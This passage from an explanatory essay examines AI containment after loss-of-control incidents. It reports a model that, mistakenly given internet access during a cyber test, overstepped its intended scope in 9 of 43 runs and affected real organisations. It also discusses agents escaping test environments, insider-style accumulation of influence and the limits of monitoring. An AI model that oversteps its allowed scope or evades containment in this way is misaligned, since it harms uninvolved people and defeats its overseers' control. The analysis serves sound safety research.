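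Control in these tests depended on the evaluators' belief that the models were in a closed environment with a small action space, but the models could reach much of the internet. In the terms of Ramadge and Wonham's test, the evaluators had left out events that the system could produce. An evaluator who wants to rely on isolation should use trusted software to try to reach an outside address before each run, because they can't tell from the instructions or a network diagram that the connection is closed.

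The false belief also gave models that trusted their instructions less reason to hold back, because an attack on a simulated server harms nobody. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A more careful model might have stopped when the evidence began to contradict its instructions, which would have prevented some harm even on a badly configured network.

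Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Internet access made this possible, but the model didn't do this in the other 34 runs, so access alone didn't determine its behaviour. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

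Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which revealed three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

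*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock systems down after such incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what AI can do. The January case supports this. The company had no reason to close a sandbox it didn't know was open, and a search of the logs came only seven months later.

### Will containment survive more capable models?

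One response to the incidents is to strengthen containment. On this view, the failures were largely ordinary security mistakes, such as an open network connection or unnecessary permissions. Companies know how to correct these mistakes and can do so without understanding a model's goals.

Others, such as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, expect AI systems to defeat containment as they become more capable. In a 2022 essay, Cotra argued that a model trained on people's ratings might behave well only until it could take control of the ratings. Cohen and colleagues share this worry about long-term planners. If they are right, a sandbox's success with today's models would be little evidence that it could hold much more capable ones.

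In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) propose what they call a middle ground between cybersecurity and AI safety. They say the prevailing view among safety researchers is that the incidents are mainly a crisis for alignment, which will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. In a 2025 essay, they distinguished a system's capability from its power, which they defined as its ability to change its environment, and argued that people can limit power even as capability grows. This comes close to saying that type matters more than capability, because a system's permissions and connections determine much of its power.

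How far this works depends partly on whether a capable model can use its ability to gain access that nobody gave it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a company network that AISI built with no deliberately planted way in and put through threat modelling and a security design review. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

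So the same network that kept out one model gave no protection against its successors on the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Its training seems to have made it less likely to break rules, even as its capability made it better at breaking into networks. AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the public version might refuse the task. But a refusal depends on the model's training, and containment was supposed to work without relying on that.

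Some barriers may still hold despite this result. A payment monitor with two states is small enough to check completely, although the software and hardware around it remain a danger. A company network is harder to check because any of its many programs and connections may contain a flaw. Defenders can also use capable models. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, points out that much of cyberdefence consists of finding weaknesses no later than attackers do, then fixing them. A company could have the strongest available model attack its sandbox before putting an agent inside, though the next model may find a way out that this one missed. Control evaluations measure whether safeguards would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to get around them.

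Sourbut also notes that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape, and infiltration of an organisation by an AI acting as an insider, remain hypothetical. The incidents so far are therefore clearer evidence for improving containment than for the prediction that it will eventually fail.

The insider case is the hardest for containment because the agent doesn't have to break out of anything. In a response to NIST's inquiry, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that an agent with legitimate access could gather data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. For example, an invoice assistant that is allowed to email suppliers could gradually give one of them an advantage without breaking any rule that a monitor enforces. The company could remove the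 assistant's email access, but it would then lose much of the work it wanted done. If the company keeps that access in place, it depends on how training has shaped what the model tends to write, and on someone noticing the pattern in time.
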